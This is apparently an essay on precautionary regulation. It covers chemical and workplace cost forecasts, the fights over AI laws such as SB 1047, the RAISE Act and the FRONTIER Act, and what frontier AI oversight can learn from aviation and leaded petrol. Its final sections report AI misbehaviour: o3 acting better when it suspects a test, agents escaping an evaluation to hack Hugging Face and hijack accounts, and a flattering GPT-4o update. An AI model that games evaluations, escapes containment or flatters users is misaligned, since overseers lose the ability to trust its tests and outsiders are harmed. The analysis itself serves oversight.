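Scientists also rarely produce strong evidence that something is harmless. Hansen and Tickner point out that the World Health Organization's cancer agency had placed only one substance in its "probably not carcinogenic" group. Undecided cases can turn out either way. The 32 include cyclamate, which later reviews largely cleared, and Teflon. Researchers have since linked a chemical used to make Teflon to six diseases.

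The share of false positives depends heavily on the undecided cases. Excluding the 24 cases in the three middle categories, where there was no rule or the complaint was about something else, leaves 64. False positives make up 6 percent of those if all 32 undecided risks are real, and 56 percent if none are.

Cox also disputes the "real" cases. He objects that Hansen and colleagues counted a risk as real because a company had contaminated its own product, because nobody knew of a safe dose, or because a regulator had made a deliberately pessimistic assumption. In one case they assumed that children swallowed contaminated soil, and treated this as evidence that the danger from dioxin was real. They also took some statistical associations as proof of cause.

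Cox has a point. Hansen and colleagues required 67 percent confidence to call a risk false, but required only a hazard and some exposure to call one real. They counted monosodium glutamate, a flavouring that the FDA regards as generally safe, as a real risk. Hansen and Tickner accept that other researchers might sort the cases somewhat differently.

Their definition also leaves out the common complaint that a rule can be wasteful even when the danger is real, as with the very expensive ban on asbestos shingles. Hansen and Tickner say that whether a rule is excessive is highly subjective, and they didn't try to judge this for all 88 cases.

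The study shows that critics of precaution have proved few of their examples, and that some of the best known are wrong. This is some evidence against the critics, because they had every reason to pick strong cases. But it does not support Hansen and Tickner's conclusion that fear of false positives is "misplaced". Nobody knows what share of early safety rules prove needless, and the figure could be well above four in 88.

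### The four false positives

Only two of the four were safety rules on a product or technology. In the corn case, the Department of Agriculture decided in 1971 to have farmers plant more corn because it expected a crop disease to do as much damage as it had the year before. The swine flu case was a vaccination campaign.

That campaign was also the only one of the four known to have killed people. In January 1976 a flu strain similar to the one that caused the 1918 pandemic infected soldiers in New Jersey, and one died. President Ford decided to vaccinate the whole country. About 40 million people were vaccinated before officials stopped the campaign, after reports of Guillain-Barré syndrome, a rare nerve disease. By mid-December they knew of 107 cases, including six deaths. The epidemic never came. One adviser had suggested making the vaccine but storing it until there were clearer signs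 of an epidemic. That would have avoided most of the harm, but other officials thought distribution would then take too long.

Irradiating food kills bacteria and insects. In 1968 the FDA withdrew permission to irradiate canned bacon, because animals fed irradiated food had fewer surviving young. The agency approved no further uses until the 1980s, by which time the World Health Organization had concluded that food irradiated at ordinary doses was safe. The Department of Agriculture estimated that irradiating a tenth of American poultry would save up to $50 million a year. But shoppers have been reluctant to buy irradiated food, so the delay probably cost less than that estimate suggests.

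Hansen and Tickner think the regulators acted reasonably on what they knew in both the saccharin and the irradiation cases.

### Vinyl chloride: an industry that lost

Firms that oppose a rule usually forecast its cost, and governments that give way can rarely check the forecast. The American plastics industry lost such a fight in 1974, so its predictions can be compared with what happened.

Vinyl chloride is a gas that factories turn into PVC, the plastic used in pipes, flooring and cable. In January 1974, B. F. Goodrich reported that workers at its plant in Louisville, Kentucky, had died of angiosarcoma, a liver cancer that affects no more than about 30 Americans a year. According to the Second Circuit appeals court's 1975 ruling in *Society of the Plastics Industry v. Occupational Safety & Health Administration*, 13 workers in the industry had died.

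The limit for vinyl chloride in workplace air was 500 parts per million. Dow Chemical had recommended 50 in 1961, after its scientists found liver abnormalities in animals at 100, but the industry kept to 500. In January 1973 companies learned that rats breathing 250 parts per million had developed liver and kidney tumours, and they kept this confidential for months.

The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which regulates American workplaces, cut the limit for vinyl chloride to 50 parts per million as an emergency measure in April 1974. Days later, an industry-funded study found angiosarcoma in mice exposed to that level. OSHA then proposed allowing no detectable exposure for workers. This was precautionary, since the gas was clearly deadly at high doses but nobody knew whether any dose was safe.

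The industry's most alarming forecast came from the consultants Arthur D. Little, who put the possible losses at 1.7 to 2.2 million jobs and $65–90 billion of production a year. *Availability of Polyvinyl Chloride for Wire and Cable Threatened*, a trade magazine article of August 1974, explains that they assumed every PVC resin plant in the country would shut immediately and customers would find few substitutes within a year. Nobody had shown that the rule would cause such a shutdown. In Rolman (1974), *Vinyl Chloride Costs On Safety Seen High*, a labour leader calls the figures "blackmail", and the Labor Department disputes that the rule would stop production.

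Foster D. Snell, a consultancy that OSHA had hired, made a better estimate. It put the cost at about $1 billion and doubted that engineering could get PVC plants below an average of 10 to 15 parts per million. OSHA still set the limit at 1 part per million, averaged over eight hours, and required respirators where engineering controls fell short. The industry sued and lost, and the judges said manufacturers needed "more faith in their own technological potentialities".

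*Gauging Control Technology and Regulatory Impacts in Occupational Safety and Health* (1995), by the Office of Technology Assessment, which advised Congress, reports that the main manufacturers complied within 18 months. That was sooner than the industry had offered to get PVC plants down to an average of 10. They spent $228–278 million, about a quarter of Snell's estimate. Production capacity fell only modestly, and there was little sign of financial strain.

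Snell did not anticipate a new process for stripping leftover gas out of the plastic, which a company began selling within a year and which also made production more efficient. A Tenneco executive had told the 1974 hearings that leaks cost the industry 5 percent of its product, so manufacturers stood to gain by catching the gas. By 2019 they were making 15 billion pounds of PVC a year, according to the Vinyl Institute's *Vinyl Industry Top-line Facts* (2019), compared with 5.4 billion in the mid-1970s.

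### Forecasts and actual costs

Vinyl chloride is an extreme case, partly because OSHA did little cost analysis of its own in 1974. The Office of Technology Assessment also compared forecasts with results for later workplace rules:

| Rule | Official forecast | Actual | Main reason for the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cotton dust in textile mills, 1978 | $280 million a year | $83 million a year | Mills were buying modern machines anyway |
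| Lead in smelters, 1978 | $150 million of investment | $20 million at most | Most plants relied on respirators and hygiene, and did not meet the limit |
| Ethylene oxide in hospitals, 1984 | $24 million a year | Slightly more | Many hospitals went beyond the rule |
| Formaldehyde in foundries, 1987 | $11 million a year | $6 million a year | Foundries switched to a different resin |
| Window-cleaning and similar platforms, 1989 | $1.7 million a year saved | Between $0.6 million saved and $0.4 million lost | Developers put up fewer tall buildings than expected |

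The cotton rule was a bargain because it helped cut serious lung disease from 20 percent of textile workers to about 1 percent. The lead rule cost little because it achieved less than OSHA had planned, so its low cost doesn't show that regulation is cheaper than predicted.

Harrington, Morgenstern and Nelson (2000), in *On the accuracy of regulatory cost estimates*, made the same comparison for 28 rules, mostly American ones on pollution and workplace safety. Regulators had overestimated the total cost of 14 and underestimated it for 3. Their estimates of the cost per unit of pollution removed were more accurate. For rules from OSHA and the Environmental Protection Agency, these estimates were often right, and the wrong ones were about as likely to be too low as too high. Much of the error in total cost arose because the rules removed less pollution than expected, as when plants only partly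 complied with an OSHA rule on fumes from coke ovens.

Harrington and colleagues' 1999 working paper, which covers 25 of these comparisons, gives other reasons for high estimates. Regulators often calculate the most a rule could cost, so that the rule survives a challenge in court. They may also weaken a rule at the last minute without revising the estimate. Companies protest when an estimate is too low, but have no reason to correct one that is too high.

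Some forecasts were too low. When the Environmental Protection Agency banned aldicarb, a pesticide, the substitutes worked much less well than the agency had predicted, and it allowed aldicarb again in some places. Tighter emissions inspections for cars led to repairs that cost slightly more and reduced pollution far less than forecast. Adding a third, high-mounted brake light to cars cost about twice the official estimate, though Harrington and colleagues left this rule out of their study because it concerned road safety.

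These comparisons mostly test governments' forecasts. There is less evidence about industry's. The American Prospect magazine found a dozen cases in which researchers had compared a forecast with the actual cost. Every forecast was too high, and all but one were at least double the actual cost. Harrington and colleagues criticise a similar review of a dozen rules for including industry forecasts, which may be strategic, and for comparing some forecasts with later forecasts instead of actual costs. They also describe a 1980 study by the consultants Putnam, Hayes and Bartlett, which found that the Environmental Protection Agency's forecasts of capital spending ranged from 26 percent too low to 156 percent too high. Industry's overestimates were somewhat larger, but the data were rough.

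Averaging the ratios of forecast to actual cost can also exaggerate the bias. If one forecast is double the actual cost and another is half of it, the ratios are 2 and 0.5, which average 1.25 even though the two errors are proportionally equal and opposite.

All these figures leave out some costs. Regulators rarely count the managers' time a rule takes up or the innovations it discourages. In two economic models, the long-run cost of American environmental regulation is 30 to 50 percent higher than firms' direct spending on it, though nobody has tested such models against real outcomes.

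An industry's forecast is therefore some evidence that a rule will be expensive, but weak evidence of how expensive. It is least reliable when it assumes that plants will close and nobody will find a substitute. Legal Planet's *Misestimating Regulatory Costs* (2022), a comment on a reappraisal of the American rule on mercury pollution, recommends letting firms choose how to comply and including a way out if costs prove much higher than expected. That seems a better response to an uncertain forecast than dropping the rule.

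### What goes unrecorded

Researchers can check a forecast only if the rule takes effect, so a warning that persuades a government to drop a rule is never tested. Regulators are also more likely to adopt rules that look cheap, so the adopted rules should include many whose cost they underestimated. Harrington and colleagues still found more overestimates than underestimates, which suggests that the tendency to overestimate direct costs is real. But their sample is small, and economists may have chosen to study rules they liked. Eight of the 25 rules in the working paper used market incentives such as tradable permits, and regulators overestimated the cost of at least seven of those.

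Memorable cases also get repeated more than dull ones. The Cry Wolf Project's *OSHA Vinyl Chloride Standard Quotes* collects the industry's statements from 1974, which campaigners have good reason to keep repeating. Few people remember the ethylene oxide rule, for which officials' cost forecast was about right.

Harmless relaxations are also easy to forget. The decision to let twin-engined airliners fly further from an airport left a detailed record because the FAA kept counting engine shutdowns. The FAA's 1964 decision to exempt three-engined jets altogether attracted far less attention.

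The hardest cases to find are useful products that nobody made. Kosters observed in the 1979 essay *Counting Costs* that regulatory costs are largely hidden because they end up in prices or in lower returns to shareholders. A product that a company abandoned at the design stage does not even have a price. Unlike people with mesothelioma, who can sue, the people it would have helped do not know they lost anything.

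Differences between countries can reveal some of these losses. Americans could see the drug lag because British patients already had the medicines, and cyclamate's long use in Europe suggests that the American ban is unnecessary. Garnett and Parsons mention a comparison of how Europe and the United States regulated 100 risks, which found that neither was consistently more cautious, so there should be useful evidence in both directions. Such comparisons don't help when every country adopts the same rule, or when a product is so expensive to develop that no company will make it for one market alone.

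To properly estimate how often early rules prove needless, researchers would have to list rules as governments made them, then check each one years later, regardless of the outcome. In September 1995 the Office of Technology Assessment urged OSHA to routinely collect data on the results of its rules. Congress had already voted to stop funding the office, which closed that month.

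## What have AI developers asked to loosen, and what have they won?

Nobody can check an industry's forecast of what a rule will do if the rule never takes effect, and several AI rules never have. Since 2023, a US president has revoked a federal rule on frontier models, a governor has vetoed a state bill, and New York has weakened its own rule before it took effect. Developers wanted some of these changes and opposed others, and they have lost some of their biggest fights.

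### The 2023 reporting order

President Biden set the first American rule on frontier models in an October 2023 executive order. Any company training a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, more than any known model had used at the time, had to report to the Commerce Department on the training run, its protections against theft of the model and its safety test results. The order did not stop anyone from releasing a model.

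The leading developers did not campaign openly against President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI. In July 2023, before the order was issued, seven companies, including OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic, had promised the White House that they would test their models and share information about risks. The opposition came from venture capitalists, Republicans and trade groups such as NetChoice, whose members included Google and Meta. In their 2024 platform, Republicans promised to repeal the order, which they said hindered innovation.

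On 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, President Trump revoked President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which required developers of the largest models to report their safety test results to the government. The saving to industry was probably small, since only a few companies trained models that large and they were already testing them. But the government lost its only general right to learn about these models, and it did not set up a substitute until June 2026.

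### California and New York

SB 1047, a 2024 California bill, would have gone much further. It covered models that took more than 10²⁶ operations and $100 million to train. Developers would have had to write a safety plan, be able to shut the model down and hire an outside auditor every year. The bill would also have barred them from releasing a model with an unreasonable risk of causing mass deaths or $500 million of damage.

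Anthropic wrote in July 2024 that it would support the bill if legislators changed it. It objected to a new state agency for frontier models and to fines before any harm had occurred. In August legislators dropped the agency and limited most fines to cases of actual harm or imminent danger. Anthropic then said the benefits probably outweighed the costs. OpenAI, Google and Meta still opposed the bill, and OpenAI argued that such rules should come from the federal government. Elon Musk, who owned the developer xAI, supported the bill, as did more than 100 current and former employees of AI companies.

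Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. He wrote that it applied only to large, expensive models, so it might give the public false confidence while smaller models did harm. That criticism of the threshold is fair, but it better supports extending the bill to more models than vetoing it.

A year later Newsom signed a milder law, SB 53. It requires large developers to publish their safety plans, report serious incidents and protect whistleblowers. Legislators dropped a requirement for outside audits before passing it. Anthropic endorsed the bill. OpenAI asked Newsom to treat companies that met federal or European commitments as complying with California's rules, and the law allows something similar for incident reports.

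New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025. Technology companies and investors pressed Governor Kathy Hochul to weaken or veto it. She signed it that December, after legislators agreed to amendments that brought it close to California's law.

| Measure | Bars release of a model with an unreasonable risk | Deadline for reporting an incident | Highest fine | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
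| SB 1047, final version | Yes | 72 hours | 30% of the cost of the computing used in training | Newsom vetoed it |
| SB 53 | No | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | $1 million | In force since January 2026 |
| RAISE Act, as passed | Yes | 72 hours | $30 million | Legislators amended it |
| RAISE Act, as amended | No | 72 hours | $3 million | Takes effect in January 2027 |

The amendments cut New York's highest fine by 90 percent and removed the only duty that could have kept a dangerous model off the market. Developers also got similar rules in two large states. OpenAI and Anthropic both spoke in favour of the final version.

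### Europe's delay

OpenAI also lobbied on the European Union's AI Act. According to documents that Time published in June 2023, it had told officials that a general-purpose model such as GPT-3 was not in itself high-risk. The Act does not class such models as high-risk but gives them a separate, lighter set of duties, with extra safety duties for the most powerful. All these duties began to apply in August 2025.

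A month earlier, the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus and the French AI developer Mistral, had asked for a two-year pause. The European Commission refused, but in November 2025 it proposed a narrower delay for high-risk uses of AI, such as screening job applicants. Companies would have until December 2027 to comply instead of August 2026, and until August 2028 for AI built into products such as medical devices. Negotiators for the European Parliament and national governments agreed on those dates in May 2026.

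The Commission's main reason for the delay, a reasonable one, was that the technical standards that companies needed were late. The duties on frontier models stayed in place. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic signed the voluntary code that explains how to meet them, while Meta refused.

### Overriding the states

After Trump revoked the federal order, the states had the only American rules on frontier models, so developers sought federal preemption of state laws. In March 2025 OpenAI proposed that the federal government exempt companies from state AI laws in return for voluntary cooperation on federal testing. Google also asked for a national law to override state ones.

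The House of Representatives went further in May 2025 and passed a budget bill that included a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called the ban "far too blunt". State lawmakers, attorneys general, consumer advocates and some Republicans also objected, according to eWeek's *AI Regulation Preemption Bill Could Reshape Enterprise Compliance*. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban.

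Republican leaders tried again that November to bar states from enforcing their AI laws, as Keely Quinlan of StateScoop reported in *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws* (2025). They considered putting the bar in the annual defence bill, but the version Congress passed that December did not include it. On 11 December 2025, before the Senate's final vote on the bill, Trump signed an executive order that told the attorney general to set up a task force solely to challenge state AI laws. The order also made states with "onerous" laws ineligible for some federal broadband money. In March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard".

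The president cannot repeal a state law. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) describes how the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) has made that argument at each step. In July the Federal Trade Commission proposed a statement that federal law already overrides a state law like Colorado's where the two conflict, and EPIC replied that the agency had no such power. By the end of November no court had ruled on either claim.

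Federal pressure may still have worked without a ruling. In 2024, Colorado passed a law to stop AI systems from discriminating in decisions such as hiring. After xAI and the Justice Department sued, the state replaced it in May 2026 with a law based mainly on notices. The lawsuits don't fully explain the change, because Colorado's governor had wanted to revise the original law since he signed it. In Utah, a Republican's bill on frontier models died in the state senate after the White House sent a letter opposing it, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). The pressure did not deter every state, and Illinois legislators passed a frontier-model bill, SB 315, in May 2026.

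### The FRONTIER Act

The main federal bill began as a draft that Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published in June 2026. It would have barred states for three years from enforcing laws "specifically regulating the development of any artificial intelligence model" (The Daily Signal, *Lawmakers Introduce Draft of Bill Preempting Some State AI Regulations*). House Democrats' commission on AI opposed the draft within hours, according to the law firm DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). Charlie Bullock, in *Congress Should Do Something* (2026), judged the draft the best federal plan yet for frontier safety, but thought its sweeping preemption made it harmful overall.

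Obernolte and Trahan introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act, on 23 July. Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) sets out three levels of duty, each of which adds to the one before:

| Who | Main duties |
|---|---|
| Any developer of a model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations | Publish a report on each new frontier model; report serious incidents |
| Developers with over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending | Publish and follow a safety plan; pass an independent audit every year |
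| Developers with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending | Give a government-licensed evaluator continuing access to check whether safeguards are adequate |

The spending and revenue figures cover three years. Fines could reach $1 million per violation per day. The Commerce Secretary could also suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, for 45 days on a preliminary finding or 90 on a full one. A catastrophe here means an incident that the model materially contributed to and that caused at least 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage.

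In return, the July bill would have barred states from imposing new duties on developers for catastrophic-risk transparency, audits or incident reports. Trahan's office named the laws of California, New York and Illinois as targets. The bill would have added audits and emergency powers that the California and New York laws lack, but it would also have stopped states from going further if the federal rules proved too weak, so it was not clearly a relaxation. According to Trahan's office, the consumer group Public Knowledge switched to supporting the bill because it left alone state laws on child safety, privacy and consumer protection.

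On 19 November, after Democrats had won control of both chambers, Trahan announced a change to floor preemption, so that states could keep or pass stronger laws. Her new summary doesn't settle how to compare state and federal laws. New York's law gives developers 72 hours to report an incident but requires no audit. If a federal law required an audit but allowed more time for the report, someone would have to decide whether to judge New York's law "more protective" as a whole or clause by clause.

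The bill has not become law. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported in mid-September that no AI bill had reached the House floor. Trahan has not yet published the full text of her new version, and any bill Congress does not pass by early January will lapse. In *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, Smith (2026) expects the new Congress to leave much of the patchwork of state laws in place but thinks it could pass a federal standard.

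### Voluntary reviews and audits

The White House has moved some way back towards oversight since spring 2026. Bullock traces the shift to April, when Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with unprecedented ability to carry out cyberattacks. On 2 June Trump signed an order asking some companies to let the government examine frontier models for 30 days before release. Days earlier David Sacks, a venture capitalist who had advised Trump on AI, had called unnecessary regulation the biggest threat to American innovation, according to the Chinese state broadcaster CGTN (2026).

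In August the leading companies agreed to a voluntary framework for these reviews, but the government did not publish it. Nolan (2026) reported in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* that smaller developers were unhappy. In September a coalition that included Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group, asked Trump to release the framework (ARI, *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework*, 2026).

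On 29 September SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic signed a White House accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight. Reports in Stan (2026), in *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord*, say that Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, pitched the idea to Trump and then drafted it. Microsoft and Amazon attended the signing but did not sign. In early December the companies and the government agreed the first dates:

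- By 31 December 2026, each company is to form a team to monitor model safety, hire an outside auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls.
- By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls. It will also "aim" to have an independent board committee review its compliance.

Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that the accord is voluntary and sets no date for the auditors to finish. Each company hires its own auditor, whereas the FRONTIER Act would make the largest developers use evaluators licensed by the government. The accord did not loosen any federal rules, because there were hardly any left to loosen. It matters to developers because Congress might accept it as a substitute for a law.

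### Where the developers differ

Developers do not all want the same rules. In May 2023 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, suggested to the Senate that a federal agency license the most powerful models. Two years later he told senators that requiring government approval before release would be "disastrous". Anthropic supported SB 53 and opposed the ten-year bar, but it has tried to shape the federal law that might replace state laws.

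In October 2026 Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026) reports that safety advocates considered it weaker than the FRONTIER Act. Under Anthropic's draft, evaluators would not need a licence, and the government could block a model only by convincing a court that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Commerce Secretary could act first and the developer could appeal. Anthropic's draft would also have overridden some state laws, but the company said that wording was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it. Anthropic may sincerely support regulation and still prefer a version that leaves it more control. Requiring a court's approval first protects developers against careless or political orders, but it could delay action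 by days in an emergency.

Spending on lobbying has grown quickly. MIT Technology Review reported in January 2025 that OpenAI spent $1.76 million lobbying the federal government in 2024, up from $260,000 the year before. Anthropic's spending rose from $280,000 to $720,000. According to disclosures for 2025, each of them spent about $3 million that year, and Meta, which also lobbies on many other subjects, spent about $26 million.

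Election spending is much larger. The Wall Street Journal reported in August 2025 that a group of political committees called Leading the Future had started with more than $100 million. Its backers included the venture firm Andreessen Horowitz and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president. The group wanted a single national framework for AI. Its first target was Alex Bores, the New York legislator who had sponsored the RAISE Act and was running for Congress. On the other side, Anthropic announced in February 2026 that it was giving $20 million to Public First Action, which supports candidates who favour AI safeguards.

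### The developers' reasons

Developers complain most about the patchwork of state laws. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a technology trade group, counted 1,134 state AI bills in 2025, of which 131 became law. A company that sells an AI hiring tool nationwide may well face conflicting demands. The complaint is much weaker for frontier models, because only a few states have acted and New York rewrote its law to resemble California's. Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project, a campaign group, objected that the June draft of the bipartisan federal AI bill would replace "a state floor with a federal ceiling", according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. A federal law that set only minimum requirements would remove this objection, but companies could still face different rules in different states.

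Another argument is that regulation would help China overtake the United States. This is a serious concern because a lead in AI has military value, but some rules would slow companies much more than others. A ban on releasing some models could delay them by months, whereas publishing a safety plan should cost a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars very little. China also regulates AI. Since 2023 it has required many companies to pass a security assessment and register before offering chatbots to the public, though the government is mainly concerned with political content.

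Developers and investors often say that rules burden small firms most. SB 1047 gave them some reason to worry, since people who build on open models feared that developers would stop releasing them if they could be held liable for what others did with them. Later laws largely address this by putting their main duties on large companies. The FRONTIER Act would exempt anyone who had not trained a model above 10²⁶ operations, and audits would begin only at $1 billion of spending. Small developers have a different problem with the voluntary approach, because those outside the White House talks cannot read the rules that their larger rivals helped negotiate.

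Opponents of regulation also say that the catastrophic risks are unproven. This argument was stronger in 2024 than it is now. In July 2026 OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and the evaluator METR found that about 700 agents had taken part. Nobody died, and the incident doesn't prove that a catastrophe is likely. But reporting such incidents takes little effort and would show how common they are, so uncertainty about the risk is a poor argument against requiring it.

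### The $600 billion estimate

The best-known figure for the cost of state AI laws comes from the tech trade group CCIA. In November 2025 its chief economist, Trevor Wagener, estimated that overriding these laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. About $561 billion of that is extra tax revenue that Wagener expects from faster AI adoption, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

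Federal taxes take about 17 percent of American economic output. At that rate, collecting another $561 billion would require about $3.3 trillion of extra output, a little under 1 percent of what the country is likely to produce over the decade. State AI laws would therefore have to be holding back the economy by that much. That would be a very large effect for 131 laws, many of which deal with narrow subjects such as faked images in elections.

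The estimate depends on CCIA's assumptions about how much state laws slow adoption and how much adoption raises productivity. If the laws slow adoption by half as much as CCIA assumes, the extra revenue should fall by about half. If they speed up adoption, for example because customers trust regulated products more, preemption could cost the government money. The estimate also covers only the federal budget, so it leaves out any fraud, discrimination or accidents that the laws prevent.

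The figure is even less useful for judging rules on frontier models, because it covers every kind of state AI law. Even the July version of the FRONTIER Act would leave nearly all the laws behind it in place. Most of the estimated cost comes from the assumptions, as with the plastics industry's 1974 forecast. Conflicting state laws plausibly cost something, but CCIA's estimate gives little idea how much.

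### Is this regulatory capture?

*How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) draws on interviews with 17 AI policy experts about how companies influence American regulation. Fifteen described companies setting the agenda by shaping which problems officials discuss and which solutions seem realistic. Thirteen mentioned direct advocacy, ten mentioned influence over academic research (for example through funding), and nine mentioned companies controlling what information others see. The experts worried most that this would lead to no regulation, weak regulation or rules that favoured some goals too heavily over others.

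The study is useful for deciding where to look for capture, but it cannot show capture by Carpenter and Moss's standard. It reports what 17 people thought before most of these fights took place, and it did not measure whether any policy changed as a result.

The developers' record does not meet that standard overall. The vote on the ten-year bar went almost unanimously against them. Connecticut's governor signed a broad AI law in 2026 after CCIA asked him to veto it, and the leading federal bill has moved away from what the industry wanted. New York's amendments come closer, because lobbying preceded changes that greatly weakened the law, but matching California's rules was also a legitimate public reason for those changes.

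The federal reviews and the accord deserve the most suspicion. One of the companies that signed the accord reportedly wrote it, and the public cannot read the framework for reviewing models before release. The reviews could still be better than none, and officials may have good security reasons to keep some test methods secret. But nobody outside the government and the companies can tell whether the reviews are strict or whether the companies had them weakened. Publishing the framework without the sensitive test details would let outsiders judge it.

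## Is frontier AI enough like these industries to learn from them?

Relaxing safety rules turned out differently for aircraft engines and leaded petrol, in large part because airlines could count engine shutdowns, while doctors could not see the IQ points a child lost to lead. Frontier AI resembles aircraft engines in some respects and leaded petrol in others, so it helps to compare them one feature at a time.

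### Measuring safety before release

Developers test their models before release, and outsiders test some of them too. OpenAI says outside tests of GPT-5 covered deception, hacking and the planning of laboratory work. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) reports that tests by British and American government institutes found safety issues that developers fixed before release.

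Testing a model is also much cheaper than testing an aircraft. But even if a developer ran a model through a million simulated tasks and none went wrong, there could still be up to about 3,000 failures in a billion real tasks, by the same reasoning as for a million harmless DNA clones. This also assumes that the model behaves the same way in tests as in use.

That assumption is doubtful. In 2025 OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, trained OpenAI's o3 model not to take covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule. The rate of covert actions in tests fell from 13 percent to 0.4 percent. But the model often wrote in its reasoning that it might be in a test, and it misbehaved less when it did. The researchers could not rule out that this explained part of the improvement.

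Car regulators have faced a similar problem. In 2015 the Environmental Protection Agency announced that Volkswagen had installed software that recognised official emissions tests and cut pollution only during them. On the road, the cars emitted up to 40 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides. Volkswagen's engineers cheated on purpose, whereas nobody programmed o3 to recognise tests. But in both cases the remedy is to measure the product in ordinary use.

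Much of a model's ordinary use happens inside the company before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of the finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face break-in, because the trouble arose much earlier in development.

### How soon harm shows

OpenAI agents running on unreleased models escaped from a test of their hacking ability and broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, as Cameron (2026) recounts in *OpenAI admits its agent went rogue, triggering a major hack*. Hugging Face reported the intrusion in mid-July. On 21 July OpenAI said its models were responsible, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Models Breach Hugging Face During Cyber Evaluation* (2026). The cause of the harm therefore became public within about a week, compared with decades for leaded petrol.

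The warning signs took longer to become public. Sabin (2026) reported in *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* that OpenAI had missed or failed to act on several in the weeks before the breakout. In September, Claims Journal's *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Probed Hugging Face for Weaknesses* (2026) reported that agents had hijacked Hugging Face accounts and probed the site as early as May. There had also been plenty of warning about the DC-10's cargo doors before one blew off in service.

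The break-in also harmed an outsider before OpenAI had released the models, so a rule that applied only at release would not have covered it. The closest older parallel is Uber's test car, which killed a pedestrian who was not involved in the test.

Dmytro Sizov (2026) reports on the Ukrainian news site InternetUA that, from late August, new cases of AI agents acting outside their instructions came to light every week or two. If such incidents stay frequent and mostly minor, regulators could learn from them as the FAA learned from engine shutdowns. But the FAA had an agreed definition of a shutdown and tracked the rate across the world fleet. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (Dave, Truong and colleagues, 2026) contrasts AI evaluation with aviation and clinical trials, where disclosure, independent audit and incident reporting are mandatory.

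Investigators of AI incidents also have weaker powers than the NTSB, which has a legal right to examine a crashed airliner. After the break-in, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) spent six days at OpenAI's offices, with the company's permission, and wrote *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* from that visit. The Decoder reports that METR, the evaluator that employs Wijk and Cotra, has called for independent investigations into root causes, which could take weeks or months.

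OpenAI called the break-in a "warning shot" (Muncaster 2026, *OpenAI: Hugging Face Incident a "Warning Shot" to the World*). One of the investigators agreed in a post on Planned Obsolescence, a blog about AI, but added that it "might be the last one we get". More capable agents could leave fewer traces, in which case a fall in reported incidents would not show that agents had become safer.

Some harm from AI could build up as slowly as lead poisoning. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to cover emotional dependence on chatbots and encouragement of self-harm, which the California and New York laws leave out. A doctor might never connect one patient's decline with a chatbot. As with leaded petrol, it could also become hard to find unexposed people for comparison.

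### Undoing a release

A hosted model runs on the developer's computers and customers use it over the internet, so the developer can withdraw it faster than regulators have grounded aircraft. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update that made its GPT-4o model flatter users. OpenAI's tests had not caught the problem, but it began removing the update within days. By comparison, the 737 MAX stayed grounded in the United States for 20 months while Boeing fixed it.

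Some developers instead publish a model's weights, the numbers produced by training that determine how it behaves. Anyone can then copy the model, run it privately and remove its safeguards. The developer cannot recall the copies, just as nobody could recover the lead that cars had already spread along roads. The emergency suspension in the FRONTIER Act could stop a company from offering a hosted model, but it could not stop people from using copies they had already downloaded.

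This makes it more important to test models before publication, including for the worst case. Before OpenAI published the weights of its gpt-oss models in August 2025, its researchers trained the larger one further to make it as dangerous as they could in biology and hacking. It still did worse than o3, which OpenAI already offered to customers. Outside reviewers examined the work. The test resembled the polyoma experiment, in which scientists created the recombinant bacteria they feared. But the gpt-oss result may not hold for as long as the polyoma result, because better computing or training methods could later make the same weights more dangerous.

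Published weights also have a safety advantage, because outside researchers can study the model without asking the developer's permission.

### Who can look inside

The FDA can keep a drug off the market until the company hands over its trial data. No American regulator has that power over frontier models, and the government's pre-release reviews are voluntary. The outsiders with the most access are private evaluators whom the developers have invited.

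Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) announced employee-like access for a team from METR, a nonprofit. The team's six members have company laptops and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk staff. Anthropic cannot veto their reports. It can require them to remove information in narrow categories agreed beforehand, such as customer data. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a removal was justified.

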